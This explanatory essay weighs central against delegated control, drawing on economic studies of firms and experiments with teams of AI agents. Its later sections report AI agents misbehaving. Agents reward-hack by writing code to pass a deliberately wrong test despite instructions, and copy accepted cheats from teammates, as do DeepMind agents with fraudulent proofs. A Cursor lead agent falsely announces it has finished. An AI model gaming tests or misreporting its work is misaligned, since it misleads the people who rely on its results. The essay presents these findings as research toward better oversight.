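Inexperienced company commanders in Ukraine refer hard decisions to their brigade, much as factory workers stop to ask their manager. Military cases are few, and people remember them because something dramatic happened. Economists can survey large numbers of firms, including uneventful ones, to see whether better communication usually goes with more central control.

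The most useful evidence comes from *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013; published in *Management Science* in 2014). It begins with ambassadors, who lost authority as technology changed, and nurses, who gained it. Ambassadors once made decisions about war and peace because their governments were so hard to reach, but they rarely make major decisions now that they can easily ask the government at home. Nurses can now diagnose many complaints that used to need a highly trained doctor, because they can easily look things up.

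### Garicano's model of asking upward

The reasoning comes from a model that Luis Garicano, who co-wrote the study, published in 2000. In the model, workers learn to solve common problems and take rare ones to a manager. Training workers costs money and answering their questions takes the manager's time, so the firm has to choose how much its workers should know.

Suppose workers can solve a share F of their problems, and each question takes up a fraction h of the manager's day. If every worker meets one problem a day, each uses h(1 − F) of that day on average. The manager's span of control is the number of workers whose questions fill it:

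span of control = 1 / (h(1 − F))

A manager who works ten hours a day and spends an hour on each question has an h of 0.1. Workers who face one problem a day and can solve 80 per cent of them ask a question roughly one day in five. Fifty workers then bring ten questions a day, which fills the manager's ten hours. If a better link cuts each question to half an hour, but the workers solve only 60 per cent of their problems, they bring twenty questions a day, which also take ten hours.

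| Time per question | Share workers solve themselves | Span of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour (h = 0.1) | 80% | 50 |
| 30 minutes (h = 0.05) | 80% | 100 |
| 30 minutes (h = 0.05) | 60% | 50 |
| 30 minutes (h = 0.05) | 50% | 40 |

Easier communication can therefore reduce the share of decisions workers make without changing how many workers each manager directs. That number may also rise or fall, depending on how far the workers' share drops.

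The workers' share falls because some training stops being worth the money. Suppose the manager costs the firm $400 a day, and a certain fault makes up one problem in twenty. At an hour per question, asking about that fault costs an average of $2 per worker per day (0.1 × 0.05 × $400). If teaching a worker to fix it costs $1.50 a day, the firm should teach him. If a better link cuts each question to half an hour, asking costs $1, and the firm should let him ask instead. Cheaper training has the opposite effect. If software cuts the cost of training to 50 cents a day, the firm should train him even with the better link.

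Central control can therefore be efficient, and a shift of decisions upward is not by itself evidence of harm. In a firm that moves from the first row of the table to the third, workers decide less, but the firm still solves every problem, needs no more managers and spends less on training.

The formula applies to any superior who answers questions, even an AI agent directing other agents, but it leaves out much of what went wrong in the military cases. In Garicano's model, managers know everything their workers know and more, so their answers are always right. The officers in the Saigon embassy, however, knew something their superiors didn't, because they could count the people still waiting. The workers in the model also choose when to ask, whereas many of the generals in Singer's interviews intervened uninvited.

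In the model, the link also never fails. If it did, workers in the third row would be stuck on 40 per cent of their problems, compared with 20 per cent in the first row. General Milley had a similar worry about jammed radios.

### A survey of 950 manufacturers

In the summer of 2006, a team from the London School of Economics interviewed plant managers by telephone. Bloom and his co-authors matched the answers from about 950 manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries to a commercial database of the technology at each site. Half the plants had 153 employees or fewer. The interviewers scored the answers without the managers' knowledge and without knowing how well each firm was doing.

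To measure a plant manager's autonomy, the interviewers asked how much he could invest without permission from headquarters. They also asked who really made decisions about hiring a permanent shop-floor worker, introducing a product, and sales and marketing. They scored those last three answers from one, if headquarters decided everything, to five, if the plant manager did. The researchers then put all four answers on a common scale and averaged them.

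To measure workers' autonomy, the interviewers asked who set the pace of work and who allocated tasks. The researchers counted workers as autonomous only if they mostly decided both, which was true in under 8 per cent of cases.

They then compared firms that used three technologies with firms that did not:

- **Enterprise resource planning (ERP)** puts a company's data on production, stock, orders and finance into one system. If a fire closes a supplier of filters, for example, a plant manager can see at once how many filters are left, which orders are at risk and who else sells them.
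- **Computer-aided design and manufacturing (CAD/CAM)** helps workers on the shop floor solve design and production problems themselves.
- **An intranet** here means leased lines or similar private links between a company's sites, which make it cheaper to ask and to instruct.

The results below allow for differences in country, industry, size, education and the number of computers.

| Technology | What differed | Size of the difference | Statistically significant at 5%? |
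|---|---|---|---|
| ERP | Plant manager's autonomy | 0.19 standard deviations higher | Yes |
| Intranet | Plant manager's autonomy | 0.19 standard deviations lower | Yes |
| CAD/CAM | Chance that workers are autonomous | 10 percentage points higher | Yes |
| Intranet | Chance that workers are autonomous | 4 percentage points lower | No |
| CAD/CAM | Plant manager's direct reports | About 28% more | Yes |
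| Intranet | Plant manager's direct reports | About 2% fewer | No |

As the model predicts, tools that inform local staff are associated with more autonomy, and tools that make communication easier are associated with less. The result for intranets and plant managers is the most relevant to remote command, but it is only just statistically significant at the usual threshold. The CAD/CAM results also call for caution, because only about 3 per cent of the sample used it.

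The differences are also modest. Bloom and colleagues calculate that if intranets became 60 per cent more common, a rise of about 21 percentage points, plant managers' autonomy would fall by 0.04 standard deviations. They consider this effect substantial, because matching it would take a 38 per cent cut in the share of graduates. But a change that small would be very hard to notice in any one company.

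The ERP result is the more surprising one, given the history of generals and drones. Headquarters could see more of what was happening in the plant, yet plant managers had more autonomy in firms that used ERP. One likely reason is that plant managers saw the same data. In a separate survey of German and Polish firms, IT managers thought ERP informed top and middle managers about equally well. At Uruzgan, the headquarters had the video, but the captain who ordered the strike did not. A database of filters is very different from a battle, but the comparison suggests that the effect of giving headquarters more information depends heavily on who else gets it.

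### Did the technology cause the difference?

A company that already liked to run its plants from headquarters would have more use for private lines to them. In that case, the habit of central control would come before the intranet.

The researchers note that firms with ERP are somewhat more likely to also have an intranet, yet ERP is associated with more autonomy and intranets with less. A hidden cause would have to produce both patterns, and the researchers see no obvious candidate. A taste for control might be one, if controlling headquarters buy intranets while independent plant managers ask for the better data that ERP provides. However, the researchers point out that independent plants may find it harder to agree on a shared database, which would make the true effect of ERP larger than it looks.

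They also tried to isolate differences in technology that had nothing to do with a firm's habits. SAP, the leading seller of ERP, is based in the small German town of Walldorf, and firms closer to it were more likely to have ERP. Distance from the town should not otherwise affect how much a plant manager may decide. For intranets, they used the price of leased lines, which varied between countries because of regulation and mattered more in industries that relied on such lines.

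Both methods found effects in the same direction as the simple comparison, but roughly ten times as large for ERP and fifteen times as large for intranets. Such a jump is a warning sign, because distance and prices predicted the use of technology only weakly, and weak predictors can give wildly wrong estimates. Economists often want a test score (the first-stage F statistic) of at least ten, and the published figures imply about five for ERP and three for intranets. The ERP estimate also relied on only 161 firms, and the intranet estimate was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Bloom and his co-authors think the effects are more likely to be causal than not, though they acknowledge that their predictors are weaker than they would like. Their view seems fair for the direction of the effects, but not for their size.

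They are more convincing when they compare their explanation with others:

- If the technologies mainly helped plants coordinate with one another, intranets should go with more autonomy, because local managers could settle matters without headquarters.
- If they mainly helped superiors check on subordinates, ERP should go with less autonomy.
- If they mainly automated routine work, CAD/CAM should leave workers with fewer decisions.

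The survey contradicts all three predictions. Allowing for plant managers' bonuses made little difference to the results. They also weren't clearly different in multinationals, in firms that worked in several industries, or where the plant and headquarters were on separate sites, although coordination should matter more in all of these.

The study's main limitation for the question of micromanagement is that it measured who made decisions, not whether the decisions were good. Easier communication goes with centralization, which could be efficient, harmful or a mixture of the two. Decisions about hiring and new products also allow days or weeks for a reply. A manager who waits a few days for permission to buy a machine loses much less than a patrol that waits ten minutes for permission to move.

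### More people reporting to the chief executive

Chief executives of large American companies also have more managers reporting directly to them than they used to. Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf used pay surveys that began in 1986 to study more than 300 firms, which averaged almost 50,000 employees. The average number of these managers rose from four in 1986 to seven by the early 2000s, when they wrote their paper, according to *The Flattening of Corporate Management*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. There were also fewer levels between the chief executive and the lowest managers responsible for a profit, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine.

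The number of direct reports alone does not show whether a chief executive is delegating more or taking more control. A chief executive with seven direct reports has less time for each, so they may decide more alone. But he may also have removed the person between himself and a division so that he could run it more closely. Similarly, in the table for Garicano's model, fifty subordinates may be solving 80 per cent of their problems or 60.

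As the hierarchies flattened, firms gave shares and other long-term rewards to more of their managers. Paying people for results makes sense if they have some power over those results, so this is weak evidence for delegation over central control. But a firm might also want its managers to care about the share price while they follow orders.

Better communication is only one possible cause of the wider spans. Chief Executive's *Why CEOs Are Taking on More Direct Reports*, which draws on Wulf's later work with the consultant Gary Neilson, suggests that turnover may have played a part, because new chief executives benefit from large teams and more chief executives are now new to the job.

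The trend has recently reversed at the top. The Official Board's *Why top companies are slimming their C-suites* reports that in the world's 500 largest companies, the average number of executives reporting to the chief executive fell from 12.0 in 2022 to 10.9 in 2025. The average fell by 13 per cent in North America but rose slightly in Asia-Pacific and Latin America. Communication did not become slower or more expensive in those three years, so something else must also affect how many people a chief executive wants to direct.

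Further down the hierarchy, some managers' spans are still growing. Harter's *Span of Control*, an analysis for the polling company Gallup, found that the average American manager had 10.9 direct reports in 2024 and 12.1 in 2025. A minority of very large teams pulled up the average, while the median stayed at about five or six. Newsweek reports spans of up to fifty in parts of the German company Bayer.

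Fortune (2026) argues that junior staff lose most from wide spans of control, because a boss with twelve people instead of six cuts coaching first. In Garicano's terms, learning becomes harder for them, and they may ask more questions of a manager who has less time to answer.

Gallup's surveys suggest this is avoidable. Among employees who strongly agreed that they had received meaningful feedback in the past week, about seven in ten were engaged in their work, whatever the size of their team, compared with one in four of the rest. Gallup sells training to managers, and engaged employees may be easier to talk to, so the gap probably overstates the effect of feedback.

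The largest recent study, *Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025), counts layers of management, the corporate equivalent of echelons. It uses the online résumés of seven million people at more than 3,100 American public companies and ranks jobs by how people moved between them. If many people go from one job to another and few come back, the second is probably more senior. The average company had ten layers, and the number has been falling.

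Companies with more layers of hierarchy had higher profit margins and less volatile share prices than others of similar size in the same industry. They also spent more on overheads and earned less revenue per employee. Ewens and Giroud warn that these are correlations, and that profitable companies may simply be able to afford more managers. Still, the figures don't support the idea that a tall hierarchy is bad for business in general.

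They also found that companies removed layers of management after adopting artificial intelligence. They measured adoption by counting job advertisements for people with AI skills. Garicano's model predicts this reduction, because workers who can find answers more easily need fewer managers to ask. The result was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and it does not show who took over the decisions those managers used to make.

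## Teams of AI agents: experiments with central and distributed control

Bloom and his co-authors could not tell whether decisions in the factories they studied were good, but researchers can test this with teams of AI agents. They can give several teams the same task, change only who takes orders from whom, and count how often each team succeeds. The results depend heavily on the task. In one large comparison, an orchestrator raised the success rate on financial questions by about 80 per cent but halved it on a crafting game.

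### What each agent can read

A language model becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop and lets it use tools, such as web search or a file editor. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) describes each member of a team by its model, its role and its tools. The role is a written instruction, and one of the tools may send messages to other agents. So ten agents can be ten copies of one model with different instructions.

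Copies of a model share everything it learned in training, but not what each has read since. Beyond its training, an agent has only the text in its context window, which is limited in size. If one agent finds a useful fact, the others don't have it until it reaches them in a message or a shared file. So AI agents have local knowledge too, although they can pass it on much faster than a platoon leader can.

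Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025 by the company that makes the Claude models, describes a typical team with an orchestrator:

1. A lead agent reads the user's question, makes a plan and saves it to memory in case its context window overflows.
2. It creates several workers and gives each one part of the question.
3. Each worker searches the web separately, with its own context window.
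4. The workers send their findings back in condensed form.
5. The lead agent combines the findings and either creates more workers or finishes.

The lead agent never reads most of the pages its workers read. Like a general who relies on reports, it can easily miss something a worker left out.

Each message takes computation to write and more for every agent that reads it. Messages also fill part of the reader's context window, and an agent may have to wait for a reply before it can continue. Ten workers who report to one orchestrator need ten links, while ten agents who all talk to each other need 45. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that tokens per agent on software projects fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose again.

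Most commercial products have an agent in charge. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists Kimi Agent Swarm as a team with one orchestrator. It classes OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code as hierarchies, in which an agent can create other agents below it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, however, "orchestrator" means an ordinary program that delivers messages and tracks tasks. Such a program makes no judgements about the work, so it has little in common with a commander.

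### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- **Independent agents** each work alone, and a final step joins their answers together without comparing them.
- **Workers under an orchestrator** report only to the orchestrator, which checks and combines their work.
- **Peers** debate in rounds until they agree.
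- **A hybrid team** has an orchestrator, but its workers can also talk to each other.

The researchers, from Google and MIT, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations. Every team had the same tools and prompts, and the same total number of tokens as the single agent. The table below shows the average percentage of tasks each completed in five of the six sets.

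| Task | One agent | Independent | Orchestrator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| Office work | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| Fixing software | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |

Teams did far better than a single agent on financial analysis and far worse on crafting tasks. On other tasks, using an orchestrator or a group of peers made little difference. Hybrid teams exchanged many more messages but rarely did better than the simpler kinds.

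Financial questions suit a team because they split into parts. When a team assesses a merger, one worker can read the news and regulations, another can read the company's filings, and a third can study the effect on its operations. The orchestrator then combines the findings. A single agent has to do all this in sequence and tends to search less widely.

Crafting can't be usefully divided among agents. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite into place and crafts the wall. The orchestrator instead told one worker to research the recipe, a second to check which materials were available, and a third to do the crafting. The first two jobs were pointless because looking up a recipe is instant and every agent can see the materials.

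The teams did worse at crafting than a single agent because they divided a job that one agent could keep track of alone. Dividing it hurt teams of peers nearly as much as teams with an orchestrator. Over-centralization does not explain the result, since a single agent makes every decision itself and is therefore even more centralized than a team with an orchestrator.

The sixth set, short jobs on a computer's command line, is a better candidate, because agents did better when left alone than when directed. Single agents completed 34 per cent of the jobs, independent agents 35 per cent, and teams with an orchestrator 28 per cent. However, each model attempted only 20 of these jobs, so the difference may be partly luck.

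Peers did slightly better than an orchestrator on three of the five tasks in the table. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) cites a similar result for AgentNet, a team that has no orchestrator and beat centralized teams on tests of mathematics, logic and the use of software functions.

### How much the token limit matters

The equal budget makes the comparison fair but puts teams at a disadvantage. A single agent took about seven turns per task, while a team with an orchestrator took about 28. Each trial allowed roughly 4,800 tokens on average, or about 670 per turn for the single agent and 170 for the team. The paper's formula predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, so a large team on a fixed budget would have hardly any tokens left for thinking.

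People usually build teams of agents to use more tokens on a task. On Anthropic's own research questions, a team led by Claude Opus 4, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers, did 90.2 per cent better than Opus 4 alone. The team found the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, while the single agent searched slowly and failed. But Anthropic's teams typically used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, compared with four times for a single agent. In a separate test of web browsing, the number of tokens alone explained 80 per cent of the differences in performance.

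Much of the 90 per cent gain therefore probably came from doing more work, regardless of who was in charge. Dividing the question among agents still mattered, because a single agent's context window would eventually fill up and a team had more room. Anthropic also warned that teams were a poor fit for jobs in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another. In 2025 it said this included most coding.

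Kim and colleagues call it their most robust finding that adding agents stops helping once a single agent can complete about 45 per cent of the tasks. This rule of thumb fits their results for crafting and financial analysis, but not for office work, where a team of peers did better than a single agent that already completed 63 per cent, or for command-line jobs, where a single agent did poorly and adding an orchestrator made the result worse. The statistic that holds up best under their strictest check shows only that tasks that are easy for one agent are usually easy for a team.

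The models in the study, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now well behind the best. If the rule holds, newer models need less help with these tasks, though they may need teams for much bigger ones. The lesson about dividing work is more likely to last than the percentages, because it depends more on the task than on the model.

### How errors spread through a team

An orchestrator can catch a worker's mistake before it reaches the final answer. Kim and colleagues used the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. Their estimates were 17.2 times the single agent's level for independent agents, 7.8 times for peers and 4.4 times for teams with an orchestrator.

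Measured by how many tasks went wrong, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent, so the figure of 17 for independent agents does not mean that they failed 17 times as often. The estimates from the logs also did not help to predict success once the researchers accounted for the teams' other features. Independent agents were also at a particular disadvantage because nobody compared their answers. Even a simple vote might have removed some of the errors.

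Independent agents overlooked something already established in 24 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent for peers and 8 per cent under an orchestrator. An orchestrator that receives everyone's findings can notice when one is missing. Misunderstood messages and clashes over who should do what were rare under an orchestrator (2 per cent) and among peers (3 per cent), but more common in hybrid teams (12 per cent), where workers could hear from both the orchestrator and each other.

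### Twenty agents and one shared file

Hundreds of agents working together for days have problems that small teams on short tasks avoid. Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, met many of these problems when its agents built a web browser from scratch (Fortune, January 2026). Lin writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that Cursor began by giving all the agents equal status. Each agent used a shared file to see what the others were doing and to claim a task.

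An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents could not claim the same task. Some agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three, because most of them were waiting for the lock.

Removing the locks reduced the waiting, but nobody was responsible for the browser as a whole. The agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so work continued without progress.

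These were models from late 2025, and better ones might handle a lock more sensibly. The lack of responsibility seems a more basic weakness, because if every agent may choose its own task, hard tasks can easily stay on the list.

### Orchestrators that became bottlenecks

Cursor then tried putting one agent in charge. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a planner that wrote a full plan and a lead agent that gave out the tasks. This worked much better, but every agent had to wait for the slowest worker, and the plan could not adapt to new problems.

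The company next let the lead agent do the planning as well. Its duties now included exploring the code, creating tasks, checking on workers, reviewing and merging their changes, and deciding when the work was finished. The agent began to stop at random, do the coding itself and announce that it had finished when it had not. It also would not create more than a few narrow tasks. Singer's point that a general who does a captain's job neglects his own seems to apply to software too.

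Another agent, the integrator, caused a different blockage. It checked and combined everyone's work, so hundreds of workers had to go through a single agent. Cursor removed it because the workers could resolve most conflicts themselves. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on agent teams, describes the same general trade-off, in which an orchestrator makes planning consistent but may become a bottleneck or a single point of failure as the team grows.

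Work also stalled when Cursor required every change to be completely correct. A single typo could stop the whole system, and many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. When Cursor allowed a few temporary errors, the rest of the work could continue. The number of errors stayed low and steady, and Lin suggests a final round of repairs before release.

In the design that Cursor settled on, a chief planner divides the project and gives each large part to another planner, which has full control over that part and can divide it again. Planners write no code. Each worker takes one task, uses its own copy of the code, and communicates with no other agent until it finishes. It then sends the planner a note describing its work, findings and concerns, so the planner can change its plan.

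This resembles a military chain of command with much delegation, but it isn't mission command, because Cursor's workers have no information about the wider project their tasks serve. A worker that finds its task is a mistake can report this in its note, but lacks the information to choose a better one.

### Poor instructions from the top

Lin found that Cursor's agents would follow instructions to the end, whether the instructions were good or bad. Cursor first told them to implement the technical standards for browsers, and they spent their time on obscure features that hardly anyone uses. The first version of the browser also had a basic structure that could not support a full browser, which Lin blames on the original instructions. The problem is worse with hundreds of agents, because they can build a great deal on a mistaken order before anybody notices.

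Anthropic's early lead agents gave poor orders too. Willison (2025) quotes the company's engineers on agents that created 50 workers for a simple question, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist and distracted each other with too many updates. The engineers improved the agents' behavior by rewriting the prompts. Each worker needed a goal, a format for its answer, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. That is more detail than a general would give a colonel, but the worker starts with an empty context window and has only the information the lead agent gives it.

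An orchestrator can also plan well and still fail to complete its tasks. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) tested several models as orchestrators and found that most could not delegate coherently over many steps. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 80 per cent for the structure of its plans but completed under 30 per cent of the tasks. Stronger models have since replaced it, so its low completion rate is weak evidence about today's orchestrators, but the gap between the two scores is still a reason not to judge an orchestrator by its plan.

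### A better-organized swarm

Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* reports a more careful test that Cursor ran later. Cursor had its old and new systems rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from the 835-page manual alone. Both systems used the same models for the same time, and neither could see the tests used for grading. After four hours, the old system passed between 11 and 77 per cent of the tests, depending on the models, and the new one passed between 73 and 85 per cent. All the new system's teams eventually passed every test.

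The old system's worst run, which used a model called Grok 4.5, was fast but poorly coordinated. Its agents saved changes to the code at about 70 times the rate of the new system. By the time Cursor stopped the run in its second hour, they had produced more than 70,000 conflicts, in which two agents had changed the same code in incompatible ways. The new system had fewer than a thousand in four hours. In the old run, planners unaware of each other also duplicated work, and the code ended up with three separate packages for handling database queries.

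Cursor fixed this partly by centralizing. Planners now had to make the design decisions themselves and ensure that no two parts of the team decided the same question. A neutral agent resolved conflicts between workers, who had tended to overwrite each other's changes or abandon their own. But the new rules also gave agents more freedom, by letting any agent change central code it thought was wrong, even outside its own task, as long as it left a note explaining why. Agents whose work then broke would find the note and adapt.

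Cursor changed all these rules and the software that stores the code at the same time, so the test cannot show which change mattered most. Lin also works for the company that sells the product. Still, the models were the same and the difference was large, so organization very likely mattered.

Using the most capable model to plan and a cheaper one to carry out the work saves money. The workers alone cost $9,373 when GPT-5.5 did everything, but $411 when Claude Opus 4.8 planned and a cheaper model did the rest, and the results were about as good. Lin attributes this to the fact that few moments in a big project need the best model, and a cheap one can follow a sufficiently explicit instruction.

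In Kim and colleagues' web research experiments, by contrast, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. The difference may come from the tasks. A worker searching the web has to judge what it finds, which no one can do in advance, while a programmer with a detailed design has less to decide. Cursor also never tried a weak planner with strong workers.

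### Telling an agent that it is the boss

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* reported an experiment in which hierarchy made hardly any difference. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, and all the games were bad. Some teams were only told to work together, some had set roles, and some had one agent as chief executive, with the others supposed to take assignments from it.

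The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes that never made it into the game, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted.

Cursor's hierarchy probably worked better because its software controlled what each agent could see and do. In Anthropic's experiment, one agent had the title of chief executive, but every agent had the same forum and the same access to the code. Findings about teams of agents also go out of date quickly, since models released within months of each other failed in opposite ways.

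Anthropic had more success with a looser team. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 software projects and review each other's findings. When running on Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for independent agents, though it used about four times as many tokens. But the independent agents were told to search only the core of each project, and about half of the flaws the team found were outside it. Within the core, the two methods were about equally efficient. The team's freedom to choose where to look probably explains more of the gain than the agents' communication.

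### Facts that only one agent knows

Free discussion does not guarantee that a group will use what its members know. Anthropic had groups of four agents discuss two options, such as two job candidates, and then vote. The facts that all four agents had favoured the wrong option. Each agent also had facts of its own, which together pointed to the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups running the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

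Teams of AI agents usually fail because their discussion settles on what every agent already knows, which also happens in groups of people. The agent with the decisive fact doesn't mention it, or mentions it and then gives way to the majority. In the evacuation of Saigon, the number of people still waiting in the embassy was a decisive fact that only some of those involved knew.

This is a strong argument for collecting information in one place, but it gives less support for using an orchestrator. The single agent did well because the experimenters handed it every fact. An orchestrator would have to get those facts from its workers, which might not recognize the ones that mattered. Cursor tries to solve this by having workers include concerns and surprises in their notes, as well as results.

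### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Agents can also learn bad habits from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests contained a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade agents to get round the tests and told them to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer.

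Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Catching cheats did not always stop other agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still copied it. The record showed them a method that worked, regardless of its label. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent.

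A warning from an honest teammate worked well only if it came early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat had not yet been labelled in the record, compared with 82 per cent if it had already been recorded as accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. On the first problem, 30 per cent of agents were cheating three rounds after cheating began to spread. The figure was 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, no other agents cheated, so the spread depends a good deal on the task.

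These results show that leaving agents to one another has drawbacks, but they do not make a simple case for central control, because the automatic check, the nearest thing the teams had to a superior, accepted the cheats. A single sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. Vaid recommends accepting work only if it also passes hidden tests, and making sure that warnings reach the team before any work is accepted. Both changes would improve oversight without requiring an orchestrator to make the workers' decisions.

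Hiding the workers' code from each other would also stop them from copying cheats, but it would keep them from building on honest work. A shared library helped cheating spread in a Google DeepMind experiment with 100 agents working on mathematical proofs. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, agents that browsed the library for good techniques found fraudulent proofs that the system had accepted, and some adopted the method.

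Vaid planted the first cheat in most of his experiments, and about four-fifths of his agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat. But in an earlier study that Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

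## Would AI collectives be drawn to over-centralize?

In most of those experiments, people decided in advance which agent, if any, would be in charge. An AI collective, meaning many agents that exchange messages and work towards a shared goal, might run for months and reorganize itself. Decisions could then shift up the hierarchy, as they did at Takur Ghar. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens, so most of the comparison with human commanders has to be inferred from their history.

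Human superiors stepped in for at least four reasons: they expected to answer for the result, distrusted their subordinates, missed commanding in the field, or became absorbed in a vivid picture. Stepping in did harm mainly because a superior's attention is limited and some local knowledge is hard to pass upwards. An AI collective would over-centralize only if something still drew decisions to the centre and those limits still applied there.

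### Which motives carry over

General Clark expected to answer for the bombing of Serbia, but an orchestrator has no career to lose. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, the US Air Force officer Cody Nichols (2026) points out that a commander can withdraw an agent that fails but cannot punish it, so the agent's share of the blame falls on the human who deployed it. Personal accountability for a collective therefore rests with the people above it and may weigh more heavily on them.

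Training could give an orchestrator a similar tendency. If developers reward it for the team's final result, it may learn to redo its workers' work whenever that raises the score. But it would also learn to stop when redoing the work lowers the score, so its mistakes would be corrected faster than most generals' are.

An orchestrator has less reason to distrust workers that are copies of itself. A copy with the same information would usually make much the same decision, so overruling it gains little. Detailed orders may make more sense when a strong model directs cheaper ones, as in Cursor's later system. Orchestrators would also have reason to distrust workers that cheat, but checking their results would deal with that better than making their decisions for them.

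Nostalgia does not literally carry over to AI orchestrators, since they were never captains. The nearest parallel is the lead agent at Cursor that began writing code itself instead of delegating. Its training had probably included far more programming than management. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) reports a related difficulty at OpenAI, where agents trained as a team easily fall into working independently instead of dividing the job. If that is typical, AI agents now tend to work alone, which is very different from a general's wish to run someone else's battle.

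A vivid report might distract an orchestrator much as Predator video distracted headquarters. A long, detailed log from one worker could easily outweigh fifty short notes from the others in the orchestrator's context window. That is a guess, but designers could guard against it simply by limiting the length of reports.

The designers' own motives may matter more than any of these. A company that wants to audit its agents will find it convenient to send every decision through one of them, even if that slows the work. But unlike an army, which cannot refight a battle, the company can run the same job under several arrangements and compare the results. Cursor dropped its integrator when it became a bottleneck. These comparisons would miss a weakness that appears only in rare conditions, such as a broken link to the centre.

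### Patel's case for a firm run by one mind

The best-known argument that central control would suit AI is a January 2025 essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *What fully automated firms will look like*. He imagines a Google where AI can do basically anything a human can and does every job. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, cannot directly oversee 200,000 employees. An AI version of him could, because its capacity would be limited only by the number of chips it ran on. Copies of this "AI Sundar" would replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every code change and answer every customer. Patel welcomes this as "a level of micromanagement that makes founder mode look quaint". Founder mode is the habit some company founders have of involving themselves in everything.

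His argument has three steps:

1. **Copying.** Employees who are copies of the boss share the boss's aims and judgement, so nobody works for a private goal or misjudges what matters most.
2. **Merging.** A central "mega-Sundar" absorbs what the copies learn and sends out new, specialized copies. They exchange their internal representations directly, without putting them into words, so almost nothing gets lost.
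3. **Spending.** Because a good decision at the top can be worth billions, the firm can afford enormous amounts of computation there. Patel suggests $100 billion a year.

The first step is strong, but much of what it describes is not really central decision-making. A copy that answers a customer has the customer's message and decides on the spot, using judgement that comes from the centre. This is close to Builder's ideal of the commander who could leave before the fighting starts. Patel calls it micromanagement because the same mind is everywhere, but no superior has to overrule anyone.

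Merging would centralize much more, since it gives one agent the knowledge of all the others. Sending everything to mega-Sundar is useful only if mega-Sundar can process it in time, and Patel optimistically assumes that enough chips will make this possible. In a footnote, he suggests that firms may want to keep agents communicating in discrete tokens, because a narrow channel makes the sender compress information into something useful. This is sensible, but the information left out in compression stays with the sender.

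He gives only a 25 per cent chance that firms of this kind would work roughly as he describes. He also thinks profits and losses must remain as an outside check, because a very large firm's internal plans could drift from what its customers want. He expects the conflict between bosses and workers to reappear between the AI managers, who know everything, and the shareholders, who know almost nothing.

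Imas and his co-authors, two of whom work with him at Google DeepMind, have since given part of the argument a mathematical form. They separate competence, which raises the output of a firm of any size, from coordination, which determines how well the firm works as it grows. In their simplest example, output per worker peaks at this size:

best size = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

The variable c is the average coordination score of the firm's members. The best firm size is six at a score of 0.75, 34 at 0.95, and 174 at 0.99. Above 1, a bigger firm always produces more per worker. People stay below that threshold because they have limited attention, lose detail when they hand work over, and have their own careers to consider. Copies of one model might exceed it, since they can share an objective and hand over an entire codebase or context window.

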